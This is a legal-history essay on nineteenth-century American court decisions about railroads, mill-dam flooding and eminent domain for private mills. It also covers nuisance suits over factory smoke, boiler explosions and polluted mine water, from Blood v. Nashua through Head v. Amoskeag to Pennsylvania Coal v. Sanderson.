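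In *Blood v. Nashua & Lowell Railroad* (1854), Chief Justice Shaw allowed mill owners $200 for damage from water backed up by the railroad's bridge, but nothing for the obstruction of their logs. The company's charter let it build the bridge but did not excuse it for obstructing the stream, and the water had damaged the mill owners' property. The logs were different. If the brook was too small for boats and rafts, the mill owners had no right to float logs on it, so their loss was not a legal injury. If it was large enough, everyone had a right to use it, and the bridge was a public nuisance that only a public prosecutor could attack, because the mill owners' harm, even if much greater than other people's, differed "in degree only, not in kind."

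Shaw's rule had a sensible purpose, since one prosecution could clear a river more cheaply than a hundred private suits. But it left the people who suffered most dependent on an official with little reason to prosecute a railroad that the state had chartered. In *Blackwell v. Old Colony Railroad*, the Massachusetts court later applied the rule to bar a suit by a man who alone still used the blocked stream. The judges relied on a largely hypothetical public injury, reasoning that others would suffer in the same way if they ever decided to use the stream.

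### Steam on Main Street

The railroads' most quoted early victory came in Kentucky. In 1838 the Lexington and Ohio Rail Road began running trains along Main Street in Louisville, with the city's permission and at no more than six miles an hour. It carried about 550 passengers a day for 12½ cents each, while a hired carriage usually cost between 25 cents and a dollar. Even compared with the lowest carriage fare, passengers together saved nearly $69 a day. Elisha Applegate and forty-three others, most of whom owned or occupied property on the street, sued to stop the trains. Their witnesses said that the engines frightened horses, endangered people and hurt business. After about six months, a judge ordered the company to stop running cars on that part of the street.

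In *Lexington & Ohio Rail Road v. Applegate* (1839), Chief Justice Robertson lifted the injunction. He agreed that people who bought lots on Main Street had acquired a private right to use it, which the state could not destroy without paying them. But he reasoned that they had bought subject to any use that suited a public street, which existed for transport and trade. The single track ran down the middle of a street ninety feet wide, and other traffic could still cross it. If shopkeepers lost customers because the trains carried them elsewhere, that was an ordinary result of competition.

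Robertson wrote that the "onward spirit of the age" had to have its way "to a reasonable extent", and that the common law should adapt to an improving country. The rest of his opinion is more cautious than this passage suggests. He warned that "private rights are in peculiar danger" when enthusiasm for improvement runs high. He doubted that a benefit to the general public could excuse a nuisance, and relied instead on the narrower idea that better transport was a proper use of a street. He said that the company might have run its trains too often or made them too long, and that the court would stop any abuse the residents could prove. The court ruled that they had not proved any. He also refused to make the residents pay for the company's lost business.

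Later judges gave less weight to the qualifications. In 1874, Judge Lindsay cited *Applegate* in *Cosby v. Owensboro & Russellville R. R.* and wrote that a Kentucky city's power to allow steam trains in its streets, with the legislature's approval, was no longer open to question.

New projects could also harm established companies. In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a toll bridge across the Charles River between Boston and Charlestown. In 1828 the legislature chartered the Warren Bridge close by, which would become free once its builders had recovered their costs. The first company's toll revenue collapsed, and it argued that its charter implied a promise not to allow such a rival. In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), the US Supreme Court ruled against it. Chief Justice Roger Taney read the charter as granting only the privileges it clearly stated. He worried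 that turnpike companies would otherwise demand payment from every railroad that took their traffic. Story dissented, arguing that investors would not risk money on public works if the state could destroy their value. Although the bridge company's loss was enormous, its legal position was the same as that of Bracton's miller, who had lost his customers to a new mill.

### Flooding as a taking

The distinction between taking and damage became hardest to defend when a public project flooded someone's land. Pumpelly owned 640 acres near Lake Winnebago in Wisconsin, and a dam at the lake's outlet flooded all of them. According to his complaint, the water uprooted trees, carried off tons of hay and choked his drains. The canal company that owned the dam replied that the state had authorized the dam to improve navigation. It argued that Pumpelly had suffered only an indirect loss because nobody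 had taken his land.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1871. Justice Miller thought it would be "a very curious and unsatisfactory result" if a government had to pay for land it occupied but could destroy the land's whole value for nothing. He applied Wisconsin's constitution because the federal promise of compensation then bound only the federal government. Wisconsin's judges had repeatedly treated flooding as a taking in mill-dam cases. Miller also cited a New York ruling that was older than many of the decisions the company relied on. In that case, Kent had stopped a town from diverting a stream without paying the landowner, though the state constitution did not then promise compensation.

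Miller thought some state courts had gone too far in denying compensation for indirect harm, but he still called the principle sound for many injuries. He held that the state had to pay when water, earth, sand or a structure physically invaded land and destroyed or impaired its usefulness, but added, "Beyond this we do not go." *Pumpelly* would have helped the Pennsylvania mill owner whose channel filled with water, but not Callender, since Marsh had removed earth from the street and put nothing on Callender's lot.

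*Eaton v. Boston, Concord and Montreal Railroad* (1872) extended the idea to land that flooded only occasionally. The railroad crossed Ezra Eaton's farm in Wentworth, New Hampshire, and in 1851 he accepted $275 for the damage and signed a release. The company had also cut through a ridge on other people's land that had kept the river off his fields. Floods now came through the gap and left sand, gravel and stones behind. New Hampshire's highest court held that the release covered the route across Eaton's farm but not flooding caused by work done elsewhere, and that the flooding was a taking although the railroad had never occupied the fields. The court reasoned that owning land means having certain rights in it, including the right to keep others from flooding it, and that a company that destroys one of those rights has taken property. Under Parker's approach in *Callender*, Eaton would have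 needed to show that the company had appropriated the fields themselves.

Because the law required a physical invasion, much harm still went uncompensated. In 1869 Chicago began a tunnel under its river at LaSalle Street. The work temporarily blocked a steamship company's dock and, the company said, cracked the walls of its warehouse. The US Supreme Court denied compensation, distinguishing *Pumpelly* and *Eaton* because the city had not invaded the company's land.

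Illinois had already begun to deal with such losses in its 1870 constitution, which required compensation when private property was "taken or damaged" for public use. Older constitutions had mentioned only taking. Missouri, Colorado and California adopted similar wording before 1880. The added word mattered most for owners like Callender. If a city lowers a street and a house beside it falls in value from $1,000 to $700, the owner gets nothing under *Callender* but can claim $300 under the new clause. The Illinois Supreme Court soon limited the clause to owners who could show that a project had disturbed a right connected with their property and had hurt them more than the public at large. A version of the rule in *Blood* thus survived, though an owner who lost access to a street could now often meet the test.

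A railroad's smoke and noise could make a building almost unusable without the railroad touching it. In *Miller v. Long Island R. Co.* (1880), a federal court in New York ruled that steam trains running lawfully on an authorized track were not a public nuisance. The court added that if the company abused its powers in a way that hurt all the neighboring owners alike, only the government could take action against it.

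Three years later, in *Baltimore v. Fifth Baptist Church* (1883), the US Supreme Court sided with a railroad's neighbors and upheld damages for a Baptist congregation in Washington, D.C. The congregation had used its building on D Street for many years before the Baltimore and Potomac Railroad built an engine house beside it, which disturbed services and Sunday school. The railroad pointed out that Congress had authorized it to bring its tracks into the city and build the works it needed. Justice Stephen Field answered that this did not let the company put those works wherever it liked without regard to the neighbors. People along the tracks had to tolerate the ordinary noise of passing trains, but a company that chose to repair and house its locomotives next to a church had to pay for the harm.

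## Whether a private factory dam was a public use, 1832–1906

If flooding land is a way of taking it, as the US Supreme Court held in *Pumpelly*, the mill acts had to serve a public use as well as provide for payment, because both were constitutional conditions on eminent domain, a state's power to take private property. A highway is plainly a public use because anyone may travel on it, whereas a cotton mill is a private business that can turn away whomever it likes and keep its profits.

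Most constitutions barred the state from taking property for public use without just compensation but did not mention private use. Chief Justice Gibson of Pennsylvania thought legislatures could therefore take property for private use too. In *Sadler v. Langham* (1859), the Alabama judge Stone pointed out that on this reading, an owner who lost land to a private person would have no right to compensation. Courts generally agreed with Stone, so defenders of the mill acts had to argue either that a factory dam served a public use or that the acts took no property.

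### Jobs, corn and the public good

The Boston and Roxbury Mill Corporation used the tide to power its mills. It dammed an arm of the sea beside Boston to make two basins, one that filled at high tide and one that drained at low tide. Water flowing from the full basin into the empty one turned the wheels, and a toll road ran along the top of the dam. James Newman owned mud flats in the basin that had to stay empty. He argued that the legislature could not burden his land for a private company's benefit.

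In 1832, Putnam ruled for the company in *Boston & Roxbury Mill Corp. v. Newman*. Newman's lawyer conceded that the road was a public use, since anyone who paid the toll could travel on it, but argued that nobody had a right to be served by the mills. Putnam answered that mill owners would serve the public out of self-interest, even without a legal duty, and asked who had ever heard of a miller refusing to grind corn. Factory owners also had to hire people, and he thought the workers often gained as much as the owners or more. He compared the mills to a private aqueduct, which may cross people's land to supply a city even if those people have no right to the water. Without the power to use private land in this way, he wrote, "the will or caprice of an individual" could defeat the most useful projects.

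The argument from self-interest holds only while a mill makes money. Putnam regretted that this project had not paid its investors, yet the company's right over Newman's flats was perpetual. The aqueduct is also a poor comparison for most factories, because a water company has to supply the city to earn anything, while a cotton mill can sell its cloth elsewhere.

A larger difficulty is that nearly every business does some public good. In *Jordan v. Woodward* (1855), Maine's highest court observed that the public also benefits from blacksmith shops, grocery stores and inns. If public benefit were enough to justify a taking, any owner could be forced to give up land for a neighbor's business.

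In *Fiske*, Shaw had also relied on the public's interest in mills, and he accepted Putnam's argument when the legislature itself had chosen the project. In 1845 the legislature chartered a company to dam the Merrimack at Lawrence to improve navigation and create water power. The dam backed water up a small tributary and ruined Nathan Hazen's mill. In *Hazen v. Essex Co.* (1853), Shaw held that creating "a great mill-power for manufacturing purposes" was a public use. Hazen objected that the law protected existing mills. Shaw replied that this protection came from the general mill acts, which applied to ordinary mill owners without a charter, and that the legislature could take a mill by eminent domain like any other property.

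### Shaw's theory that the acts took nothing

Shaw gave another defense of the general mill acts in *Murdock v. Stickney* (1851). Robert Murdock's land drained into a salt creek until Curtis Stickney dammed the creek for a tide mill. When Murdock sued, Stickney claimed the protection of the mill acts. Shaw wrote that the acts authorized a man to build a dam on his own land and did not rest on eminent domain. If the water then spread over a neighbor's meadow, that was because fluids seek a level, and the law only gave the neighbor a different remedy. The neighbor kept his land and could "dike out his own meadow" to stop the water. On this view, the acts regulated the right of every owner along a stream to use its power, so they did not need a public use.

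Shaw used the theory against the mill owner, Stickney. He held that the acts regulated streams that run downhill and so did not cover a tidal creek, and Stickney lost. Shaw also thought that after a century and a half of such laws, it was "too late to inquire" whether they interfered too much with private rights.

Putnam had taken the opposite view in 1832. He wrote that depriving an owner of the beneficial use of his land was a taking, and that Newman could not fill in his flats to keep the company from using them. The difference mattered in *Storm v. Manchaug Co.* (1866). Storm had begun raising a dam that would flood land upstream, and the Manchaug Company wanted to dig a canal on that land first to limit the flooding. Hoar allowed the canal, writing that an owner whose land was well suited to a millpond had no duty to keep it that way for his neighbor. Once the pond existed, however,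 the owner could not drain it. Hoar left open whether someone who had accepted a lump sum could still shut the water out.

Farmers had the right to build a dike, but it was worth little to most of them. A farmer who kept the water out had no flood damage to claim for, and the judges in *Jordan* noted that the mill owner would then owe less. If a jury would award the full $800 for the meadow in the earlier example, the farmer gains nothing by spending his own money on a dike. Suppose instead that he would not give up the meadow for less than $70 a year, which at 6 percent is worth about $1,167. A dike then makes sense only if it costs him less than $367, the difference between that value and the jury's award.

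### Owners without a waterfall

Shaw's theory is most convincing when both owners have a site for a mill dam, because the act then gives each the same opportunity to build and the same risk of being flooded by the other. But the owner of a flat meadow has no fall of water to power a mill, so he faces only the risk of being flooded.

Chief Justice Field of Massachusetts, dissenting from Morton in *Turner v. Nye* (1891), argued that flooding another owner's land was more than a reasonable use of a stream. An owner who used a stream reasonably did not have to pay for the effects, but mill owners had to pay for flooding, and Field wrote that nobody had ever supposed the mill acts would be valid without compensation. His argument answered those who could have defended Shaw by saying that riverside land had always been subject to other owners' reasonable use of the stream. Field also thought that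 a right to flood land was an interest in that land, even if its owner could build a wall against the water.

A mill pond in a flat valley may flood both the riverside meadow and the field behind it. The Massachusetts act of 1795 let a mill owner flood "any lands", including that second field, whose owner has no right in the stream for a legislature to regulate. The theory therefore does not cover that owner, and it covers the riverside farmer only by crediting him with a water right he cannot use.

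*Turner v. Nye* also extended the theory to a private trout pond. An 1889 statute let people in Barnstable County dam streams to raise "useful fishes" on the terms of the mill acts. Francis Nye made a pond of about sixty acres, all but three quarters of an acre on his own land. The other owners sued, and Morton ruled for Nye. He reasoned that the legislature could decide that fish farming was good for the state, even though Nye had built the pond for his own pleasure and profit. Morton also feared that a ruling against Nye would invalidate a similar law for cranberry growers, on which a large industry depended. Field replied that the statute as written would let one person flood most of the county's farmland, including buildings, for a private fishpond.

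Judges in other states mostly ignored Shaw's theory. In *Todd v. Austin* (1867), the Connecticut court wrote that flowage laws were "every where justified" by the government's power to take property, although Massachusetts no longer justified them that way. In *Miller v. Troost*, Minnesota's judges also treated flooding as taking a neighbor's property and asked whether the use was public.

### The courts that doubted or refused

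The Maine judges doubted their state's act but let it stand. *Jordan* began when the owner of land under a millpond in Ellsworth, together with one of the mill owners, started sinking piers in the pond to hold logs. Other mill owners sued, claiming that their right to flood the land let them use the whole pond. The court dismissed the suit. It wrote that the act went "to the very verge of constitutional inhibition" and might well have failed if the question were new. It considered a use public only if the public had definite rights in it, as on a turnpike or a ferry. The judges accepted the act because it was old and long tolerated, but they would not use it to stop a man from driving a pile into his own flooded land.

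The question was sharper in Alabama because its code let a builder take land outright. Someone who owned one bank of a stream and planned a mill "or other machinery" could take an acre of the opposite bank for the end of his dam. Stone accepted this for a gristmill that ground for toll, because customers had a right to service. But the clause also covered purely private machinery, and he struck it all down because he could not separate the two uses. He answered the argument that Alabamians had lived with such laws for decades by saying that it was perhaps "never too late to re-establish constitutional rights". By 1875 the Supreme Court of Alabama was throwing out proceedings in which the applicant had not shown that his gristmill ground for toll.

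Vermont applied a similar test to a gristmill, the kind of mill with the best claim to be public. J. Porter Tyler wanted to raise the water in Island Pond, and commissioners found his mill "of undoubted public benefit", but Judge Wheeler ruled against him in *Tyler v. Beacher* (1871). State law fixed the toll a miller could charge but did not require him to accept anyone's grain. The public would therefore gain only because Tyler might make better use of the water than his neighbors would of their land, and Wheeler did not think that made the use public. A legislature could meet this objection by requiring gristmills to serve every customer, but it is hard to see what similar duty a cotton mill could owe.

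Wheeler also explained why he would not follow Massachusetts. The Massachusetts constitution protected property "according to standing laws", and the state's mill acts were among the laws standing when it was adopted. Vermont had passed its acts only in the 1860s.

Georgia's court was stricter still in *Loughbridge v. Harris* (1871). An 1869 law let any mill builder who owned both banks of a stream use a procedure for taking land that had been written for a railroad company, and Loughbridge relied on it after his dam flooded Harris's land. Judge Lochrane held that the legislature could not let a private person decide when to take a neighbor's property. He added that even a mill with regulated tolls was not a public use that justified taking land. His objection to delegation is serious, since under a general mill act the person who wants the land decides whether to start the process. But the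 objection is weaker if a court or jury must first find that the project is necessary and useful to the public, because the builder then does not decide alone.

Michigan's act required a jury to find that a dam was a public use, but the state's supreme court still struck the act down. Cooley, in *Ryerson v. Brown* (1877), noted that a Michigan flour mill might grind only Wisconsin wheat and sell all its flour in Europe, yet a jury could still call its dam a public use because "incidentally every lawful business" helps the public. He left open some takings based on indirect benefits but insisted that the taking be necessary. He reasoned that a railroad cannot go around every landowner who refuses to sell, but a factory can use steam, so a refusal affects only the factory owner's costs. Justice Campbell added that a stream strong enough to turn a wheel could easily supply a boiler. Michigan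 had repealed an earlier mill act in 1828, after only four years, and he thought steam was the reason.

Cooley also took the landowner's reasons for refusing more seriously than the mill acts' defenders had. A millpond could bring sickness to a neighborhood, especially in flat country, and a court might later order the same dam removed as a nuisance. He admitted that some owners were unreasonable or malicious, but said the same of some mill builders. He wrote that "half the value of free institutions" was that people did not have to justify their choices about their own property.

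His reply to the holdout problem relied partly on conditions in Michigan, where, he wrote, good mill sites stood empty because nobody wanted the power, and a builder who did want it could usually get the land on fair terms. That argument would have been less persuasive in a crowded New England valley, and he acknowledged that courts had been friendlier to mill acts where water power was abundant and the soil poor. Three years earlier, in *Dumont v. Kellogg*, he had let a dam owner reduce the flow of a neighbor's stream without paying, if the use was reasonable. The decisions are consistent because neighbors have shared rights in a stream but not in a meadow. That difference is also the main weakness in Shaw's theory.

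### Wisconsin's unwanted precedent

Wisconsin's territorial legislature copied the Massachusetts mill act in 1840, and the new state's supreme court upheld it by three votes to two in *Newcomb v. Smith* (1849). Justice Hubbell thought mills deserved encouragement in a new country with little capital, and complained of the "pertinacious obstinacy of one man" who could sue every day over a small piece of land. He also wrote that after nine years important investments depended on the act, and that striking it down would be a bad start for the state's judges. The dissenters thought Massachusetts decisions were no guide, because a territorial legislature had only the powers that Congress gave it.

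Later judges regretted the ruling but followed it. The question returned in 1860, in Cole's opinion in *Fisher v. Horicon Iron & Man. Co.* According to Cooley, the court said it would doubtless have decided differently were it not for earlier decisions. In *Attorney General v. Winnebago Lake*, a Wisconsin judge wrote that the court had followed its mill-dam rulings "even though utterly in conflict with my own views".

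By then whole villages depended on their mills, and overturning the act would have exposed dam owners to suits or removal. The judges had good reason to worry about this, but they protected only one side's expectations. Mill owners who built under a doubtful statute helped make it harder to repeal or strike down, while farmers who had bought riverside land before 1840, relying on the right to keep it dry, lost that right anyway.

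### *Head v. Amoskeag*

New Hampshire passed its general mill act "for the encouragement of manufactures" in 1868. If a dam owner and a flooded neighbor could not agree on payment within thirty days, either could go to the state's highest court. The court appointed three disinterested people to decide whether the flooding was of "public use or benefit" and necessary for the mill, and to estimate the damage. Either side could have a jury instead. The court then added 50 percent to the estimate, and the mill owner gained no rights until he had paid or offered the money.

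This premium partly compensated the landowner for losing his veto. Under the New Hampshire rule, the owner of the $800 meadow would receive $1,200, which at 6 percent earns $72 a year. Even the farmer who would not give up the meadow for less than $70 a year would gain slightly. But the premium could also prevent a worthwhile mill from being built. Paying for the eight meadows in the earlier example would cost $576 a year instead of $384. That is more than the $500 the pond added to the mill's profit, so the mill owner would not build.

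The Amoskeag Manufacturing Company had spent several million dollars on mills and canals at Amoskeag Falls on the Merrimack. It dammed the river, flooded land belonging to a riverside owner named Head, and went to court under the act when they could not agree. The judgment let the company flood the land forever for $572.43, including interest and the extra half. The extra half was no more than about $191 of that sum. Head argued that New Hampshire had taken the land for a private use, depriving its owner of property without due process of law in violation of the Fourteenth Amendment.

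Justice Horace Gray, who had written *Gilmore v. Driscoll* while on the Massachusetts court, wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Head v. Amoskeag Mfg. Co.* (1885). He listed mill acts from 29 of the 38 states, though Maryland and Georgia had repealed theirs. Many of these acts covered any kind of factory. By his count, courts had struck them down in only three states, Georgia, Vermont and Michigan, all after 1870. He dismissed Alabama's decision as a remark in a case decided on other grounds. That is hard to reconcile with Stone's opinion, which declared the clause void and threw out the mill builder's proceedings because of it.

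New Hampshire's judges had upheld the act as a taking for public use. Gray declined to decide whether it was one, calling the question "so important and far reaching" that the Court should not answer it without need. He instead adopted Shaw's theory that the owners along a stream had a common interest in its power, so a legislature could regulate how they used it and require owners who gained to compensate those who lost.

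Gray supported this with other cases in which the law overrides an owner who shares property. A court can order the sale of land that two co-owners cannot divide. A majority of a swamp's owners can drain it and charge the rest, and a majority of a ship's owners can send it to sea if they guarantee its value to those who object. These comparisons only partly support the company's case. A co-owner whose land is sold gets a share of the price, including whatever the buyer will pay for its best use. Head was paid for the damage to his land plus 50 percent, but got no share in the value of the water power. The ship is a closer match, since the owners who object receive nothing from the voyage. But they share ownership of the ship with those who send it out, while the Amoskeag company owned no part of Head's land.

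The New Hampshire act also fit Shaw's theory poorly. It referred to the mill owner gaining "title", and it required a finding of public use or benefit, which would be unnecessary if nothing was being taken. Long custom was weaker support there than in Massachusetts, because New Hampshire had repealed its colonial mill act in 1792 and had no general act for the next seventy-six years. Gray thought the act's provision for full compensation was enough to answer *Pumpelly*, but paying for a taking does not make its purpose public.

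### Holmes and the nature of New England streams

Twenty-one years later, a dispute between two manufacturers brought the Massachusetts act before the US Supreme Court. The Ludlow Manufacturing Company began a dam across the Chicopee River at Red Bridge in August 1899. A year later the Otis Company began one about two miles upstream and finished it first. Ludlow's pond would make the Otis dam nearly or wholly useless. The state's highest court held that Ludlow had the better right because it had started first, and Otis argued that the act was unconstitutional.

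Holmes (1906), in *Otis Company v. Ludlow Manufacturing Company*, treated the general objections to mill acts as settled by *Head* and then added a reason of his own. He argued that flooding by mills was so familiar in New England, where water power mattered as much as mines did in Utah, that the risk might almost be called part of "the nature of property in streams". If so, a riverside owner had never held a complete right to keep the land dry, and the act took nothing the owner had. This explains why the same statute might be valid in Massachusetts but not in Michigan. The reasoning is somewhat circular, however, because the owner's right was incomplete only because legislators had been overriding it since 1714.

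Holmes did not think custom could excuse a mill owner from paying. He worried that under the rule favoring whoever started first, Ludlow could have kept Otis waiting for a year or two and then abandoned its own dam. He suggested that an upstream owner should be free to build until the water arrived, and might then recover the value of what the flood ruined. The Court upheld the act but changed the decree so that Otis could still pursue its damages in the Massachusetts courts.

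## Factory smoke, explosions and mine water, 1849–1913

Factories that ran on coal did not need millponds that flooded neighboring land, but their smoke, noise and waste water still crossed property lines. The mill acts did not cover this kind of harm, so neighbors sued for nuisance. Under Aldred's Case they should usually have won, because a business's usefulness did not excuse making the house next door unlivable.

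Some judges found ways around this rule. They could make the neighbor prove that the factory's owner had been careless, or decide that people in a manufacturing district had to put up with smoke. They could also accept that the factory was a nuisance but refuse an injunction, because stopping the factory would cost much more than the harm it did. This last approach, known as the balancing test, leaves the neighbor with damages at most. Other judges rejected these arguments, sometimes in the same state and decade.

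### Gunpowder and steam boilers

In the 1840s the Cohoes Company dug a canal on its own land in Cohoes, New York. Its workers blasted the rock with gunpowder, and flying stones damaged the house of a neighbor named Hay. Nobody proved that the workers had done the job badly, but in *Hay v. Cohoes Co.* (1849) the New York Court of Appeals made the company pay. Judge Gardiner accepted that the company had a right to dig its canal, but thought Hay's right to live in his house undisturbed came first. If the company could not dig without throwing stones onto its neighbors' property, it had to find another method or pay for the damage.

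Gardiner was applying strict liability. Hay fared much better than the owner of the Beacon Hill house had in *Thurston v. Hancock*, because the Boston diggers had removed soil from their own side of the line, while the Cohoes Company's stones landed on Hay's land.

In February 1864, a steam boiler exploded at the Saratoga Paper Company's mill in Schuylerville, New York, and flew onto Losee's land, damaging several buildings. Under Gardiner's reasoning in *Hay*, the company should have paid. But in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), the Commission of Appeals, a temporary court that helped the Court of Appeals with its backlog, ruled that Losee had to prove negligence. Commissioner Robert Earl distinguished *Hay* because the canal company had set off its explosion deliberately. He wrote that factories, machinery, dams and railroads were necessary to civilization, and that a neighbor harmed by an unavoidable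 accident received his compensation through "the general good, in which he shares".

This argument works only if the shares are roughly equal. Suppose a paper mill makes each of a town's 1,000 residents $5 better off, but its boiler explodes and destroys $2,000 worth of one man's buildings. He gets the same $5 as everyone else, so he ends up $1,995 poorer. The town still gains $3,000 overall and could easily compensate him. Earl answered that the man could also put a boiler on his own land, but that right is of little use to him if he doesn't want a boiler.

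Earl also had to reject *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the leading English decision, in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through old shafts and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The English judges held that anyone who collected something dangerous on his land had to keep it there at his own risk. According to Krauss, the Ohio Supreme Court held blasters strictly liable in 1878, accepted a version of *Rylands* in 1899 and abandoned it in 1903.

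A negligence rule makes much more sense for a boiler that explodes once than for a chimney that smokes every day. Krauss points out that the owner of a steam engine knows it will make noise and smoke however well he runs it, so asking whether he was careful avoids the question of whether his neighbors should have to bear it. Some Ohio courts still treated a business as a nuisance only if its owner ran it carelessly, unless the business was unreasonable in itself, as blasting was. *Losee* did not have this effect in New York. Three years later, in *Campbell v. Seaman*, Earl himself ruled against a brickmaker without requiring proof that he had burned his bricks carelessly.

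### Smoke and the character of the district

Judges had long considered whether a trade suited its surroundings, and in cases about older trades this usually helped the neighbors. In *Catlin v. Valentine* (1842), New York's chancellor forbade a butcher to open a slaughterhouse in a part of Manhattan where people were building houses. A smell that made life uncomfortable was enough, even without proof that it would make anyone ill. A Pennsylvania court was just as strict in 1845 with a distiller, Van Sickle, who fed distillery waste to hundreds of pigs near the Schuylkill River. He had been there for more than thirty years by the time Philadelphia expanded that far, and he thought it unjust that newcomers could complain. The court replied that no length of time gave him a right to foul the air of a city.

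Courts often treated steam-powered factories more leniently. In *Wolcott v. Melick* (1856), the owners of six houses in Trenton tried to stop a company from building a three-story factory for farm tools. New Jersey's chancellor let the company go ahead, partly because he thought a court should not forbid a nuisance that did not yet exist. He also said the nearby railroad depots and canal made the area suitable for industry. He admitted that the factory would end the area's prospects as a middle-class neighborhood, but expected factories to raise the value of the land more than houses would.

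After fumes from a copper works killed trees on a Lancashire estate, the English House of Lords held in *St. Helen's Smelting Co. v. Tipping* (1865) that people living in an industrial town had to accept some discomfort from trade, but that the character of the district did not excuse physical damage to property. The rule protected property more than health, since coughing counted as discomfort unless it became serious.

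In *Huckenstine's Appeal* (1872), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court relied heavily on the character of the district. Huckenstine fired bricks on a hillside above Allegheny City, across the river from Pittsburgh, and a lower court had ordered him to stop. The Supreme Court lifted the order. Justice Agnew noted that smoke from thousands of chimneys already hung over the city, and reasoned that residents had accepted the city's discomforts in return for its advantages.

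Agnew's argument is fair to someone who buys a house cheaply because the air is bad, but less fair to a laborer who lives beside a mill because he has to walk to work. It also excuses all later polluters in a district because of the first few. New Jersey's chancellor recognized the unfairness to laborers in *Ross v. Butler* (1868), a case about smoke from a pottery. He refused to accept that the law should protect the comforts of the rich but not the fewer comforts of working families.

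Ohio's judges were closer to Agnew. In 1861 the state's Supreme Court threw out a verdict for a man whose well a gas company had polluted, because the jury might have considered whether he was annoyed instead of whether a person of "ordinary tastes and susceptibilities" would be. According to Krauss, Ohio courts also recognized a defense called vicinage, under which a factory in a suitable neighborhood was not liable for the usual effects of its trade. He compares the defense to zoning, but a zoning plan sets out in advance where factories may go, whereas homeowners in nineteenth-century Ohio learned that they lived in an industrial district when they lost in court.

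### Weighing the factory against the neighbor

The balancing test took its classic American form in *Richards's Appeal* (1868). Richards had a house and a cotton factory near the Phoenix Iron Company's works in Phoenixville, Pennsylvania, and complained that smoke from the company's soft coal was damaging both. The state's Supreme Court refused an injunction and left him to sue for damages. It explained that a court of equity grants an injunction as a matter of "grace" and not of right, so the judge should ask whether granting one would do more harm than refusing it.

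Older practice gave this some support, since equity judges had always had discretion. But Eden's test was whether money could repair the damage, which a judge can decide without knowing how much the defendant's business is worth. The Pennsylvania court instead asked judges to compare the two sides' losses.

New York's *Campbell v. Seaman* (1876) also concerned a brick kiln. Sulfurous gas from the brickmaker's coal killed pines and spruces on the grounds of Campbell's mansion on the Hudson. Judge Earl upheld an injunction. He thought money could not adequately replace the trees around a man's home, and he held that the brickmaker's earlier use of his yard did not limit how a neighbor could later use the land next door. The brickyard produced three or four million bricks a year at a good profit, according to Rosen's *Differing Perceptions of the Value of Pollution Abatement across Time and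 Place* (1993), a study of New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Earl considered the cost of an injunction but argued that the owner would lose practically nothing by making bricks somewhere else.

The kilns' surroundings partly explain why the two cases came out differently. Campbell's estate was in the country, Huckenstine's neighbor lived under the smoke of Pittsburgh, and dead trees are easier to prove than discomfort. But Rosen found that judges in the different states also counted different harms. Those in New York and New Jersey gave considerable weight to discomfort and the loss of a clean environment, while those in Pennsylvania did not weigh them at all. In *McCaffrey's Appeal* (1884), a Pennsylvania trial judge heard about printing presses so loud that the neighbors lost sleep, health and property value, and he compared the noise to the pleasing sound of waves on a distant beach.

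Estimates of the harm an injunction would do to a factory could be just as misleading. Suppose a factory worth $500,000 does $6,000 in harm to its neighbors, and a better furnace that would end the smoke costs $4,000. The right comparison is between $6,000 and $4,000, so an injunction is worthwhile. A judge who assumes that the injunction would close the factory compares $6,000 with $500,000 and refuses. Krauss notes that this favors big business, since a large investment always makes the hardship of closing look large.

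Cheaper solutions existed. Rosen cites cases in which a defendant could quiet a shop by rearranging its machines, and newspaper reports from the 1890s of manufacturers who saved on fuel after installing smoke-reducing equipment. In *Bowden v. Edison Electric Illuminating Co.* (1899), the owner of a run-down New York lodging house won an injunction against a power company under the balancing test. The company could reduce the noise by not overloading its machinery. So the test did not always favor the richer party, though it was likely to if the judge accepted the defendant's account of what an injunction would cost.

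### Mrs. Sanderson's brook

In 1868 a Mrs. Sanderson bought land in Scranton, Pennsylvania, partly because a clear stream called Meadow Brook ran through it. Her husband had followed the stream to its source and found the water pure. They built a house, dammed the brook for a fish and ice pond, and piped water to a tank in the attic. The Pennsylvania Coal Company owned about 1,600 acres upstream. Acidic water drained from its mine tunnels and was pumped from its shaft, and all of it ran into the brook. The fish and the willows on the banks died, and the acid ate through the pipes. By 1875 the family had stopped using the water entirely.

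At the 1878 trial, the judge ended the case after hearing only Mrs. Sanderson's evidence. He reasoned that a mine has to get rid of its water and that she had not shown malice or negligence, so her loss was not a legal injury. She appealed, and the case went back and forth between trial courts and the state Supreme Court for the next eight years.

Sanderson won when her case first reached the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, in *Sanderson v. Pennsylvania Coal Co.* (1878). The company's lawyers argued that more than a thousand collieries had to pump out water, and that making them pay for the damage would endanger the production of 20 million tons of coal a year. Justice Woodward conceded that juries should not let people hamper large industries over trifles, but wrote that where the injury was real, there had to be "one rule of law maintained for all men". If judges relaxed the law for one industry,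 he reasoned, they would have to relax it for others, until a single colliery might empty a whole countryside.

Woodward also answered the argument that mine water is natural. The water had been harmless in the ground before the company came, but the company's tunnels and shaft collected it in large quantities and sent it into the brook. He quoted *Rylands* and cited an English decision from the previous year that had stopped a colliery from pumping its water into a stream that supplied a cotton mill.

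A jury found for Mrs. Sanderson in 1879, and the company appealed. In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Sanderson* (1880), Gordon noted that the lower court had faithfully followed Woodward's opinion and that the jury had blamed the mine water for the damage. The Supreme Court upheld its earlier ruling against the company. Mrs. Sanderson had also appealed, objecting to how the trial judge had measured her damages, and the court agreed with her and ordered another trial. She won again in 1885. The company appealed once more, and a divided court reversed its earlier position.

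Clark, who wrote the 1886 opinion, began with the size of the industry. Pennsylvania now produced 30 million tons of anthracite and 70 million tons of bituminous coal a year. He reasoned that if Mrs. Sanderson could collect damages, so could every other riparian owner below a mine. Juries might add punitive damages to stop the pollution, and equity judges would grant injunctions. Eventually nobody would be able to mine coal without the consent of every owner downstream.

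Clark's legal argument was that mining is the natural use of coal land, since the company could dig coal only where it lay and had brought nothing onto the property. He distinguished *Rylands* on this ground, because the mill owner in that case had built a reservoir and filled it, while the company was trying to get rid of its water. Clark compared the company to a farmer who clears a forest and dries up his neighbor's spring, or digs a well and drains the one next door. He also quoted a Pennsylvania judge who had rejected Kinsey's statement in *Merritt v. Parker* that nobody could send more water across another man's land than nature did.

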